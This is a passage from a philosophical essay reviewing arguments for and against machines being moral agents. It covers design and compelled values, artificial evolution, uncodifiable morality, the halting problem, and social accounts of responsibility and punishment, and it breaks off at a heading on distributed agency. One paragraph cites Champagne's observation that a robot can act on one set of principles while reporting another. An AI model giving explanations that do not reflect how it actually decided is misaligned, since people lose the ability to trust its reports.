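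According to Mele, a value is not authentically an agent's own if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion. A value is compelled only if it is practically unsheddable, meaning that the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Mele extends this to agents who never had any other values. If a devil created someone with unsheddable values already in place, those values would be compelled even though the devil would not have bypassed her control over her mind, since she had no such control yet.

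From this Hakli and Mäkelä get roughly the following argument:

1. A moral agent's conduct must not be rooted in compelled values.
2. Every robot needs some goal from its makers, since without one it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
3. The robot cannot shed that goal.
4. So the robot's conduct is rooted in a compelled value, and it is not responsible for what it does.

Their example of such a goal is the reward function in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behaviour with a formula and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They treat the reward function as something the robot wants. This is doubtful, because the reward function belongs to the training process, and a finished system can run without it. The finished system pursues whatever goals the training happened to produce, if any. The engineers still caused those goals,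 but whether the system could abandon them depends on the particular system.

The third premise also fits badly with what Hakli and Mäkelä have granted. They illustrate shedding with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he becomes uneasy, has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether anyone could even imagine a robot doing this. But a robot that can adopt whichever values reasons best support could do much of what the son did. One basic goal might stay fixed, but people may have fixed goals too, such as avoiding pain, since nobody chose to dislike pain and hardly anyone can stop disliking it.

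Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing shape people, but they argue in a 2019 paper that "the relevant issue is the kind of determination", not external determination itself (quoted in Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency*, 2023). Yet in 2016 they had written that compulsion need not come from an intentional agent. On that view, evolution can compel as well as an engineer can, and the argument begins to apply to humans too. They could reply that human drives leave a person more room to form other values, but then they would have to show that a machine's goals could not leave as much.

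### Design as covert manipulation

People create both companies and machines to serve a purpose, so if being designed excuses machines from moral responsibility, it seems that it should excuse companies too. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, wants to excuse machines while still holding companies responsible.

He first distinguishes controlling someone's options from controlling how she chooses. Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can act only in ways that harm Z. Y might still be responsible for ruining Z's reputation, if that is what Y wanted to do. Suppose instead that X tampers with Y's mind, so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y can perform the same acts as before but is no longer responsible for them. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this second kind of control covert nonconstraining control, because its victims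 do what they want but someone else has secretly decided what they want.

Courtenage thinks that the makers of every machine settle what it will seek and how it will choose, because they want an assurance that it will achieve their goal. A facial recognition system that sorts possible liars from everyone else cannot add a category for faces it likes, or stop work because it disagrees with the method. Like Keshet, he denies that randomness amounts to free choice. A person who rolls a die has decided to let the die settle the matter, whereas a machine follows its random numbers because its design makes it do so. He also thinks that a machine that rewrites its own code is no freer, because it judges what needs rewriting by the standards of the original design.

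Courtenage's manipulation argument does not apply to companies, because they have people as parts. Courtenage says that a company supervenes on its members, meaning roughly that what it decides depends on what they think and do. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its members care about the environment, a concern they did not get from the company's articles of association. A machine's users and supervisors are not parts of it, so its design controls it completely, whereas a company's design controls the company only partly. Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent.

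This last step proves too much. The brainwashers replaced Beth's values but left her memory and intelligence alone. If only total manipulation excuses, Beth is as responsible as Ann, and the analogy loses much of its appeal. If partial manipulation can excuse, companies need another defence. Hakli and Mäkelä also start from the fact that groups have human members, but draw the opposite conclusion. They say it would be unfair to hold a group itself responsible because its members control its purpose and how it makes decisions. Courtenage has to show that the members' freedom becomes the company's own, not just that the company has members.

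Courtenage concedes that a weakly designed robot might be free enough to be responsible, much as people can act freely despite their teachers' influence. His example is a robot whose makers give it the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn from happy people how to do this. He does not say how weak the design must be, but if there is a threshold, his argument excludes only tightly designed machines.

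### An overnight change and a planned childhood

Beth acquired her values overnight, whereas Clara acquires hers through her upbringing. Before Clara is born, her parents decide that she will be a doctor who puts her patients first. They choose her school and her books, take her to visit the sick, and praise her whenever she is kind. At thirty she is just what they planned, and she is glad of it. Most people would blame Clara if she neglected a patient. Anyone who makes a no-go argument from design must therefore identify something that excuses Beth and the machine but not Clara.

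The difference between Beth and Clara cannot be the existence of a plan, since Clara's parents had one. It doesn't seem to be speed either, since Beth would hardly be better off if the brainwashers had taken ten years. Derk Pereboom, whose cases Gudmunsen discusses, imagines neuroscientists who program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, which causes him to decide on a murder many years later. Pereboom thinks it doesn't matter whether the programming came seconds or decades before the decision.

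A more promising difference is that Beth lost values she already had, while Clara lost none. The philosopher John Martin Fischer draws a similar distinction. He thinks a man whom neuroscientists manipulate as an adult is not responsible, but a man they program from the start can be, because the way of reasoning they gave him is his own. By this standard, a newly built machine is like Clara, since nobody erased earlier values to give it the ones it has.

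Mele's own work gives little support to using his history condition against machines. In another of his cases, a being called Diana assembles a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Gudmunsen reports that, according to Mele, people who think responsibility is compatible with determinism should see no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe. Hakli and Mäkelä can appeal to Mele's earlier remarks about the devil, but they need a reason to treat an engineer as more like the devil than like Diana.

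Clara seems to differ from Beth because she took part in forming her own values. As she grew up she could ask why the sick mattered, find them tedious, or come to admire an aunt who had run away to sea. Her parents' plan worked only because she responded as she did, whereas Beth would have ended up with Ann's values whatever she thought of them. The argument from design depends on the agent's own judgement having had no chance to affect which values it ended up with, as in Beth's case. This is a matter of degree. Small children judge very little of what they absorb, and a cult can leave a child so little room for judgement that she resembles Beth more than Clara.

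Most current machine learning resembles Beth's case more than Clara's. Developers decide which outputs to reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system accordingly. The system's outputs affect what the algorithm does next, but the system has no recognised way to examine a proposed value and refuse it. Retraining a finished model to change its values is even closer to what happened to Beth, because there may be earlier values to erase. However, a language model learns much from text whose writers had no plans for it, and learning does not in itself require developers to exclude the learner from decisions about its values. If a system could weigh the values its developers proposed, and its judgement affected the outcome, its training would be more like Clara's childhood.

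### Artificial evolution

Gudmunsen looks for a condition that would excuse Ernie and Plum without excusing everybody. He uses Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's account of an action's causal source, which is roughly the factor that most reliably makes the difference to whether the action happens. If a woman goes home because she decided to, her decision is normally the source, since across many circumstances she would have gone if she had decided to go and stayed if she had not. If somebody had earlier implanted in her an unshakeable disposition to go home, the implanting would be the source. Gudmunsen's condition is that an agent does not act autonomously when another agent's action is the causal source of what it does, even if the other agent did not intend the result.

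Clara passes because her parents, though they may be the source of some of her habits, are not the source of most of what she does. Gudmunsen accepts that somebody indoctrinated from birth would probably fail. Most designed machines fail too, but unlike Hakli and Mäkelä, he thinks some would pass. Artificial life researchers build digital worlds in which simple organisms multiply, vary and compete. If moral agents evolved there, the source of their actions might be evolutionary forces, which are not agents. Gudmunsen thinks this is the most promising route to a machine that is both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons.

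Hew counts evolutionary computing as design because programmers specify the mechanisms of growth and selection. But whether the resulting organisms are designed depends largely on what those mechanisms reward. If programmers score the organisms for obedience and breed from the most obedient, they are acting like dog breeders, and Gudmunsen is inclined to count dogs as designed. If the organisms survive according to how well they cope with their environment and one another, programmers have written the rules of that environment but have not chosen the organisms' values.

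Artificial evolution can remove a designer's control, but it is less clear that this makes a machine's values its own. If a lightning strike, rather than the dean, had given Beth Ann her values overnight, no other agent would be the source of what she now does, so she would meet Gudmunsen's condition. But she would have had no more say in the change than before. Gudmunsen also accepts that a designer who picked an agent's dispositions at random could leave its autonomy intact, and it is hard to see how random choice makes values more authentic. Evolution can remove the designer's control without giving the machine the part that Clara played in her own upbringing. An evolved machine would still need some way to question and revise its values during its lifetime, and engineers might be able to give that ability to a machine they had designed directly.

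### Moral rules that nobody could write

Other arguments concern what any program could do, however it was developed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) claim that morality cannot be reduced to rules. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, develops a similar idea from philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum. He asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, not whether it could deserve blame for failing to. But a machine would also have to recognise moral reasons in order to act for them.

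Graff imagines a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine. Its makers might give it a rule to alert the family whenever refusal raises the risk of a fatal illness. Whether it should do so depends on whether the patient can decide for himself and on what his family is like (they may be overbearing, for example). The makers could add that the family must show appropriate concern, but people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and much else, so the robot would also need rules for recognising concern. Nussbaum adds that what people owe a friend depends partly on a shared history that could not be repeated with anyone else, which a general rule cannot capture because it can only mention features that recur.

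This is a strong objection to building a moral agent out of a list of moral rules. It does not rule out moral judgement in every program, because a program can consist of precise rules without containing any moral ones. A neural network's code specifies arithmetic and need not mention families or medicine. Similarly, a scientist might describe all the cells in Nussbaum's brain by general laws without producing a moral code.

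Graff accepts that neural networks can pick out features that nobody listed for them. He mentions one that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, which it extended to new examples with some accuracy. But he worries that a network may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers have found that an image classifier can recognise a panda and then call it a gibbon after changes to the picture that a person would not notice. Graff thinks that people draw similar lessons from moral examples because they share a biology and an upbringing, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. A child who is told that she did wrong also hears the tone of voice, and somebody may ask her how she would feel in the other person's place, while a network trained on labelled examples is given only the label "wrong".

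Graff considers the reply that people make moral mistakes too. He answers that we can correct a person by drawing her attention to what she missed, and can often tell whether she has understood, whereas the only remedy for a network is retraining. This contrast was sharper for networks that learned from labels alone than it is for language models, which also learn from written explanations and can respond to a request to consider the victim's point of view. Whether they grasp the point of the correction is a further question, which the uncodifiability of morality does not settle, since a correction need not be a complete rule. Graff concludes that machines may be good enough in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to particular people matters less.

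### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, appeals to a limit on computation itself. Some programs finish, and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that nobody can do this. The usual proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

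1. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and always says correctly whether a given program would halt on a given input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it asks H whether P would halt if P received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D halts.
3. Now give D its own text. If H says that D will halt, D runs forever. If H says that D will run forever, D halts.
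4. Either way H is wrong, so there is no such program as H.

Passamonti applies this to a military drone that has learned its moral commitments from data. It must destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has already chosen to strike an airbase when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields, so it has to reconsider. If its computation never finished, it would carry on and strike the base without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and points out that the halting problem rules out certainty about this. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, so he concludes that the drone is not one.

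The theorem does not support this conclusion. It shows that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts, but many individual programs provably halt, such as one that checks each number from 1 to 1,000 and then stops. Passamonti grants that the drone may well compute some of its decisions, but he says that nobody can know whether it will until it does. But an engineer could guarantee in advance that the drone reaches an outcome by adding a reliable clock that aborts the strike after two seconds without an answer. Many neural networks do not need a clock, because they perform a fixed number of calculations on each input.

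He might object that an abort triggered by a clock is not a moral decision. That is a fair complaint about how the drone decides, but it has nothing to do with whether its program halts. A human commander could also reasonably resolve to call off any attack she was still unsure about at a certain time. Failing to predict the drone's decision would not show that it hadn't made one. The theorem limits what the checking machine can do in general, and the drone might decide correctly every time even if no one could prove that it would.

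Passamonti restricts his conclusion to machines that learn their morality from data, because nobody can predict how they will behave in new situations. This is a reasonable worry, but Turing's result applies equally to programs that people write by hand. The result also applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with finite memory and no further input must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A large enough second computer could in principle determine which will happen, though in practice there would usually be far too many states to search.

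Passamonti claims that a human operator in the drone's position "would always decide", even if only to continue. But people freeze, panic and faint, and nobody can guarantee that a particular operator will not. If moral agency required such a guarantee, humans would not be moral agents either. Passamonti could reply that human thought is not computation and so is not subject to Turing's limit, but that would need its own argument, and even if it were true, an operator could still faint before deciding.

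## Arguments over moral agency as a social standing

In the arguments about consciousness and design, moral agency depends on a being's internal features or its past, whereas in social accounts it depends on practices such as praise and blame. Some philosophers have used the social view to argue that machines could be moral agents without an inner life. Others accept that view but argue that machines still cannot take part in these practices.

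### Resentment and responsibility

Most social accounts descend from P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment", published in 1962. Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone could deserve blame if earlier causes settle everything people do. Strawson asked them to look first at what blaming involves. If a stranger treads on a man's hand, it hurts as much whether she slipped or meant it, but he will resent her only if she meant it or didn't care. His resentment is a response to the attitude her act expressed. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses the reactive attitudes.

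Resentment can be out of place because the stranger has an excuse, such as not having seen the hand, or because of who she is. People do not usually resent toddlers, or adults with severe delusions. Strawson says that they instead take an "objective attitude" and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. An engineer whose robot misbehaves normally does the same when she looks for the fault and fixes it. A no-go argument implies that this is the only attitude toward machines that makes sense.

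On the common-sense view, we blame people because they are responsible. Many of Strawson's readers reverse this order and explain being responsible in terms of being held responsible. On the simplest version of their view, to be responsible is just to be held responsible by others. On a more careful version, it is to be someone whom it is *fitting* to hold responsible, by the standards of our practice of doing so. Responsibility is then like being offside in football. Nobody could be offside if people had not invented the game, but a player can be offside even if neither the referee nor anyone in the crowd notices. Likewise, responsibility depends on a human practice, but everyone can be wrong about a particular case.

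### Appearance and performance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, starts from the fact that nobody can look into another mind. We do not check whether a colleague is conscious before we blame her. Even a court deciding whether a killer was responsible reconstructs the scene and tries to imagine what he was thinking, rather than looking for his free will. Coeckelbergh concludes that people ascribe agency and responsibility based on how others appear to them, and he calls this agency and responsibility "virtual". A robot would qualify if it appeared to act freely, to understand what morality demands and to use moral imagination, so its designer, like an actor, would only need to produce a good performance.

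This view is less permissive than it sounds. Coeckelbergh thought in 2009 that neither pets nor existing robots appeared to be moral agents, and he doubted that anyone would soon build a robot that did. Until then, he would blame users and designers unless they could show that they were not responsible. He also says that virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment, so it would be enough for a robot to look unhappy when scolded. He suspects that even this pretence would do more to coarsen a society than to improve it.

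The argument is weak because evidence for a thing is different from the thing itself. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash alone, but measles is an infection. If a court convicts a man of murder and later learns that he was sleepwalking, it will say that it was mistaken about him. Coeckelbergh accepts that some reconstructions of a crime are better than others, and it is hard to see what makes them better unless they are closer to what happened. He could answer that the later evidence is just another appearance. But then a robot's appearance includes whatever engineers find when they inspect it, and they might find that its moving apology was a recording.

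Coeckelbergh's argument counts against anyone who denies that a machine is a moral agent because it lacks some undetectable inner property, but accepts other people as moral agents without checking that they have it. Because he distinguishes virtual responsibility from real responsibility and stays agnostic about what machines have inside, a defender of the standard view could accept most of his advice.

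### Reliable conduct

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, wants more than virtual responsibility for robots. She looks at which capacities our practices actually call on, and finds that they ask for surprisingly little. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame.
2. These practices respond to behaviour and shape behaviour, but they do not reach the reasons behind it.
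3. So all they require is the capacity to behave reliably as the moral rules of one's society demand.
4. A robot could have this capacity.
5. So a robot could be morally responsible.

To support the second premise, Gogoshin describes a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment did not make it wrong. But the resentment hurts the man, which gives him a new, non-moral reason to keep his promises. With enough of this conditioning, he will keep them without being told. In this respect, Gogoshin says, people are "programming one another". The method works only if people are sensitive to praise and blame, but she treats this sensitivity as the way humans come to behave well, so a robot that came to behave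 well in another way would not need it.

Her example also supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the man had missed the move because he was driving an injured stranger to hospital. His friend would have seen the same behaviour, since nobody turned up in either case, but he would probably have stopped resenting it once he heard the reason. Although he can learn the reason only from what people say and do, and they may deceive him, the reason still determines whether his resentment is fitting. Strawson's case of the trodden hand illustrates the same point. A practice that distinguishes accidents from insults depends on more than whether conduct conforms to rules, so reliable conformity cannot be all it requires.

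Gogoshin warns that anyone who asks for more may have to exclude many people from the moral community, because they too behave well mainly to avoid disapproval. She is probably right about their motives, but we can ask these people why they did something, and they can recognise or offer an excuse. A social account could require these abilities without requiring full moral autonomy, which Gogoshin places at the far end of a scale and does not recommend as a goal for robot designers.

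Daniel Tigard's view, also from 2021, leaves room for intermediate cases. According to Gogoshin, Tigard borrows David Shoemaker's distinction between three faces of responsibility. If a nurse skips a safety check, her colleagues may conclude that she is careless, which attributes the lapse to her character. They may ask her to justify it, which treats her as answerable for her judgement. The patient may resent her for not caring what happened to him, which holds her accountable for her lack of regard. Tigard thinks a machine could have the feature that matters for one of these responses but lack those that matter for the others. For instance, it might be answerable for a diagnosis without having any regard for the patient.

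Even answerability requires more than fluent explanations. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), points out that a robot can act on one set of principles and report another. He cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that most increased people's trust were not necessarily those that most improved its performance. If a separate component produces a machine's explanations, they are not based on the process that chose its actions. People misreport their motives too, but when we learn that someone's stated reason played no part in what she did, we stop treating it as her answer.

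### Joining a community

Behdadi and Munthe would ask which practices should include machines, rather than what moral agency is. They would decide this by considering the value of a machine's work, the harm it might do, and how sharing responsibility with it would affect human relationships. A simple machine might have the standing of a working dog, and one that learns and develops might gain standing gradually, as children do. When in doubt, they would rather include something that is not a moral agent than exclude something that is.

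Behdadi and Munthe's proposal lets us decide about practices one at a time. A hospital could require a diagnostic system to explain itself, and remove it after repeated errors, without anyone having to resent it. But their reasons for including a machine are mostly reasons why inclusion would be useful, and usefulness does not make blame deserved. Blaming an innocent man might prevent a riot, but he still would not deserve it. Behdadi and Munthe see a related difficulty in theories that ascribe responsibility for the sake of social goals, since these might require us to hold infants responsible if it did enough good. One could answer that usefulness justifies having the practice, while the practice's own rules determine who deserves what. But those rules would have to specify which beings can deserve blame, which is the question Behdadi and Munthe wanted to drop. Their precautionary rule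 also carries a risk, since mistakenly blaming a machine may let a responsible person escape blame.

Other philosophers make community central to what a person is. A saying in several southern African languages is that a person is a person through other persons. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took this to mean that human beings are not born persons but become persons by degrees, as they join in the life of a community and meet its obligations. Christopher Wareham, in *Artificial intelligence and African conceptions of personhood* (2021), argues that such a view seems to exclude machines but could count them as persons. Personhood includes being owed respect as well as having obligations to others, so his conclusion covers more than moral agency. On Menkiti's view, a being can fail to become a person, so a community could not make its machines persons simply by declaring them so.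 The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought that Menkiti gave the community too large a role, and that a person's own rational and moral capacities matter from the start.

Jakob Stenseke considers both approaches in a 2022 essay on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator is a robot built to be a child's companion. Whatever Klara's inner capacities, her life among people depends on how they regard her. One way to combine the approaches is to say that capacities make a being eligible for moral agency and relationships make it a member of the moral community. But if an intelligent alien landed, understood that we object to theft, and robbed the first person it met, few people would wait for a relationship to develop before blaming it. Relationships may be how a being acquires the capacities, or how others discover them, but it seems that a being who already has them can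 do wrong before it has formed any relationships.

### The accused spy and the impostor nurse

Champagne thinks that social accounts get the order of explanation backwards. He asks the reader to imagine that officials arrest her as a spy while she is on holiday in China and demand to know where a secret briefcase is. She has no idea, but state television broadcasts the story and more than a billion people blame her. Their blame cannot give her knowledge of where the briefcase is or make her guilty. Champagne infers that being held responsible is different from being responsible. He says that robots lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, and that blaming robots cannot give them those states.

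The case refutes the simple version of the social account, on which whoever gets blamed is responsible. It does not refute the careful version, because the ordinary standards of blame rule out blaming someone for what she did not do, and the billion people who blame the tourist have misapplied those standards. The tourist is also a moral agent throughout, since she can understand the charge, deny it and resent her accusers. So the case concerns whether a moral agent did a particular act, while the dispute about robots concerns whether they are moral agents at all. The case does not support the separate premise that robots lack the relevant mental states.

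Champagne also cites a news report about a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years, including in an operating room, before an official noticed that the age on her licence did not match her own. The hospital dismissed her. The health authority found no evidence that she had a nursing degree, and the head of the province's order of nurses could say only that she *could* have harmed someone. Champagne takes the alarm over her case as proof that people care whether someone really is what she seems to be, however well she performs.

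They do care, but being a nurse is itself a social standing. The woman lacked a qualification, which schools and professional bodies give to people who meet their requirements. Nobody could discover that she lacked it by examining her brain. All her colleagues treated her as a nurse, and they were wrong because she had not met those requirements. So everyone can be mistaken about who has a standing, even when that standing depends on a practice. Champagne's comparison with gold and fool's gold helps him more, since chemists can tell the two apart whatever anyone believes. But the dispute is about whether moral agency is more like gold or more like nursing.

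Champagne's albatross example is harder for a social account to handle. Sailors who credit an albatross with bringing good weather stop once they learn that it has no effect on the weather. Champagne concludes that we try to make our practices fit the facts. A defender of the careful version should agree, because praise presupposes that its target did something, and people withdraw it when they learn that this is false. The two sides then disagree about what the practice presupposes. If it presupposes only that the target understands demands and can respond to them, some machine might one day qualify.

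Champagne also cites *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which devoted an episode to whether Data, an android, could deserve praise or blame, whereas viewers needed no persuading about Worf, an alien. Champagne takes this as a sign of a strong and perhaps unchangeable intuition in favour of flesh, but admits that we may not yet know why flesh matters. An intuition that nobody can explain is a weak premise, and viewers may have this one only because they have never met an android with a mind.

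### Practices that are wrong about their members

A social account also has to avoid circularity. On such an account, a being is responsible if it is fitting to hold it responsible. If what makes this fitting is that the being is responsible, the account explains nothing.

To escape the circle, a defender of the social account has to state the standards in other terms. She might say, for example, that blame is fitting when its target can understand a moral demand, reply to it, and change course in response. The practice of holding people responsible still matters on this view because it explains why these capacities are on the list and others are not, though the individualist will object that the capacities alone are now enough. If the practice is a way of demanding an answer and some repair, it requires a being that can answer and repair, whereas if it is a way of making a wrongdoer suffer,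 it requires a being that can suffer. Someone who accepts this can still use a list of capacities in the first premise of a no-go argument, but will have reached the list by studying what people do when they hold one another to account.

Without such standards, a social account makes moral agency depend on whatever standing the powerful grant. Slaveholding societies denied enslaved people most of the standing they gave to others, so the account implies, unacceptably, that enslaved people were not full moral agents until the powerful changed their minds. Slaveholders' own practices contradict this. Their courts tried enslaved people for crimes, and so treated them as able to understand and obey the law, but refused to hear their complaints. Enslaved people also made promises, kept faith with one another and condemned those who enslaved them. By the standards slaveholders applied to one another,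 excluding enslaved people was a mistake.

Social practices can also treat too many things as moral agents. Champagne mentions medieval European trials of inanimate objects. On the simple version of the social account, an object that enough people condemned would have been guilty. On the careful version, the trials were absurd because a trial is supposed to put a charge to someone who can understand it. This answer works for statues but is harder to apply to a machine that can discuss the charge against it, because the practice's standards developed among beings who understood charges as humans do, and nobody had to settle how much of human understanding was essential.

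### Punishing a machine

In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave an argument that starts from the practice of punishment. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. He considers the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself. He rejects the machine for the following reason:

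1. To hold someone morally responsible, it must be possible to punish them.
2. Only a being that can suffer can be punished.
3. Machines cannot suffer.
4. So nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.

Sparrow sees a difficulty in building a weapon that can suffer to avoid the problem. Such a machine would deserve protection much as a soldier does, and the point of sending robots to war was to avoid risking anyone who deserves protection.

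*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, replies that guilt is at least partly a way of correcting errors. When others blame a person, her guilt leads her to revise how she sees the situation in which she chose badly. A socially useful robot would need something with the same function, and this "machine guilt" would give people a reason to criticize it. But Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, distinguish punishment from rehabilitation and tie only punishment to suffering. On that distinction, a robot that updates itself after criticism has been rehabilitated rather than punished, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

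The first premise is more doubtful, since people often blame a friend, accept an apology and let the matter drop. A fanatic who welcomes every penalty as an honour also seems as guilty as anyone, though nobody could make him suffer for what he did. Sparrow could answer that the fanatic is capable of suffering even if this penalty does not make him suffer. That would account for the fanatic's guilt, but by appealing to his capacity to suffer rather than to the possibility of punishing him. Sparrow would then need a reason to think that a being incapable of suffering could not deserve milder responses, such as reproach or a demand for repair.

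So, like the zombie case, the argument rules out retribution against machines but not every kind of blame. People who feel that somebody must suffer for a robot's crime will have to find someone other than the robot or accept that no one will.

### Accepting the practice and denying membership

Champagne rejects the social account. Sparrow's later work is more interesting for this dispute because he accepts that ethics consists partly of human practices but argues that machines cannot join them. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) takes this idea from the Australian moral philosopher Raimond Gaita.

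Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment, the father will probably live another decade in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam has been shallow about something that needed depth. If he comes to regret the decision, he cannot pass his remorse on to the app.

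Sparrow explains the difference by saying that moral problems are personal. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him and the answer would be just as good, but Adam's decision is his own to make. Other people can advise him, but the weight of their advice depends on who they are. A remark from someone who has sat by a dying parent may be worth hearing, while the same remark is worth little from a glib acquaintance and is banal on a tea towel. Gaita says that people with moral authority "stand behind" their words. Sparrow argues that a machine has no life of the kind that could give its words weight, and no face or voice that would let others tell whether it was serious or glib. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because we have no way to distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one.

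This explains well why Adam should not leave the decision to an app, but it is incomplete as an argument about moral agency, because most moral agents have little moral authority. A selfish nineteen-year-old may have no moral advice worth giving Adam, but he can still wrong Adam. To exclude machines from moral agency, Sparrow needs his further claim that no decision could be a machine's own in the way that Adam's is his, because nobody can make sense of a machine feeling remorse.

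His reason is that we grasp what remorse is by seeing it in people. According to Sparrow and Flenady, telling remorse from mere irritation at being caught depends on facial expression and tone of voice. They ask what it would mean to say that something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. We could not tell real remorse from pretence, they argue, and without that distinction the word has no use. They add that we would have to be able to feel remorse for blaming the machine unjustly. They describe these as claims about how the concepts work, and acknowledge that tying moral agency to a certain kind of body is controversial.

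People with paralysed faces can feel remorse, and readers recognise it in letters from people they have never seen. Sparrow could say that we extend the concept to these cases from the ordinary ones. But people also tell real remorse from false by what a wrongdoer does over the following months, such as whether she raises the matter when she could have kept quiet, makes sacrifices to repair the damage, and behaves differently the next time. Observers could look for all of this in a machine. Finding it would not prove that the machine felt anything, but it would give people a use for the distinction between a machine that had taken its wrongdoing seriously and one that had only printed an apology.

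Sparrow allows that a machine might establish its moral reality through its expressions and its place beside us in daily life, but he suspects that by then it would be unclear whether it was a machine at all. This makes his conclusion harder to refute but less informative. If anything that met his conditions would stop counting as a machine, then "machines cannot be moral" is true because of how he uses the word "machine" and places no limit on what people could build.

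Sparrow and Flenady also accept a social account while defending a no-go view. They follow the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people have commitments and entitlements because they recognise one another as having them. On this view, to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it and acting on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire has not really asserted it if he has no thought of grabbing his favourite toy and getting out. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot assert anything because it cannot be responsible for anything, and that its outputs give us reasons for belief only when a person takes responsibility for them.

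Brandom's theory does not by itself exclude machines. Sparrow and Flenady add the exclusion as a premise, which they support with the argument about bodies and what they describe as a near consensus. The example of the toddler may even help the case for machines. Unlike the child, a software agent that reports a corrupted file and then restores the backup has drawn the practical consequence of what it said. But the agent has still put nothing of its own at stake, and people may reasonably refuse to count its statement as a commitment until it can lose something, such as its standing as a source, and behaves as though that mattered.

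### A community that refuses

If a community refuses to hold any machine responsible, however well it reasons and whatever it does, then on the simple version of the social account machines are not moral agents in that community, and its members cannot be mistaken about this. The same robot could therefore be a moral agent in one community and not in another. Champagne predicts that people will go on demanding real moral responsibility and that the old view is too deeply rooted to change. If he is right, the simple version implies his conclusion, though for a reason he would reject.

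On the careful version, the refusal could be wrong. If the community's own standards require a being that can understand demands and answer for what it does, and a machine can do both, then the community is making the sort of error that slaveholders made about people. If its standards require a being that can feel guilt, and the machine cannot, the refusal is correct. For Behdadi and Munthe, the refusal is a policy that needs a justification, and a community might have good grounds for it even if the machine had every relevant capacity. Because communities change, a refusal does not prove on any version that machines can never be moral agents.

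Refusing to treat something as a moral agent can also help to keep it from becoming one. Gogoshin holds that human beings need praise and blame to become responsible agents, because this is how they learn what others expect of them and connect it with their own behaviour. A child whom nobody ever held to account might grow up unable to explain her actions, and people might then cite that inability as their reason for not holding her to account. Some machines may not need praise and blame, since their makers could build in what a child has to learn. But if a machine learned mainly from how people responded to it, treating it only as something to repair could keep it from developing the capacities that would make this treatment wrong.

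## Arguments over moral agency spread across people and machines

Eurotransplant uses a computer system to rank patients who are waiting for donated organs. The ranking reflects compatibility, age, waiting time, the distance between donor and recipient, and the balance among the participating countries. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, asks who is responsible for these priorities: only the people who program and use the system, or also its databases, hardware and software. Suppose the system passes over a patient who should have come first, and she dies. Someone who says that moral agency is "distributed" across the people and the computers could be making any of three claims:

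1. The whole system, people and computers together, is a moral agent.
2. The computer is a moral agent within that system.
3. The parts of the system share responsibility for the patient's death.

Philosophers often conflate these claims, but none of them entails another. A whole can be a moral agent even if its parts are not. Any adult can wrong somebody, for example, but her liver cannot, and nobody assigns it a share of the blame for what she did. So even if Eurotransplant as a whole were a moral agent, its computer might not be one, and its parts might not share the blame. A group that contains moral agents also need not be one itself. Two strangers at a bus stop are moral agents, but they do not together form a third. If one of them steals the other's bag, the thief alone is responsible, so moral agents can belong to the same group without sharing responsibility.

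People can also share responsibility without forming a further agent. If one driver is speeding and another is reading a message when their cars collide, they share responsibility for the crash, but the two of them do not make up a third wrongdoer. Those who share responsibility may all be people, so shared responsibility does not imply that any machine is a moral agent either. A machine would have to be a moral agent to share the blame, because only a moral agent can deserve blame. But it can contribute to the harm without being a moral agent, as faulty brakes can.

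### Small acts and large harms

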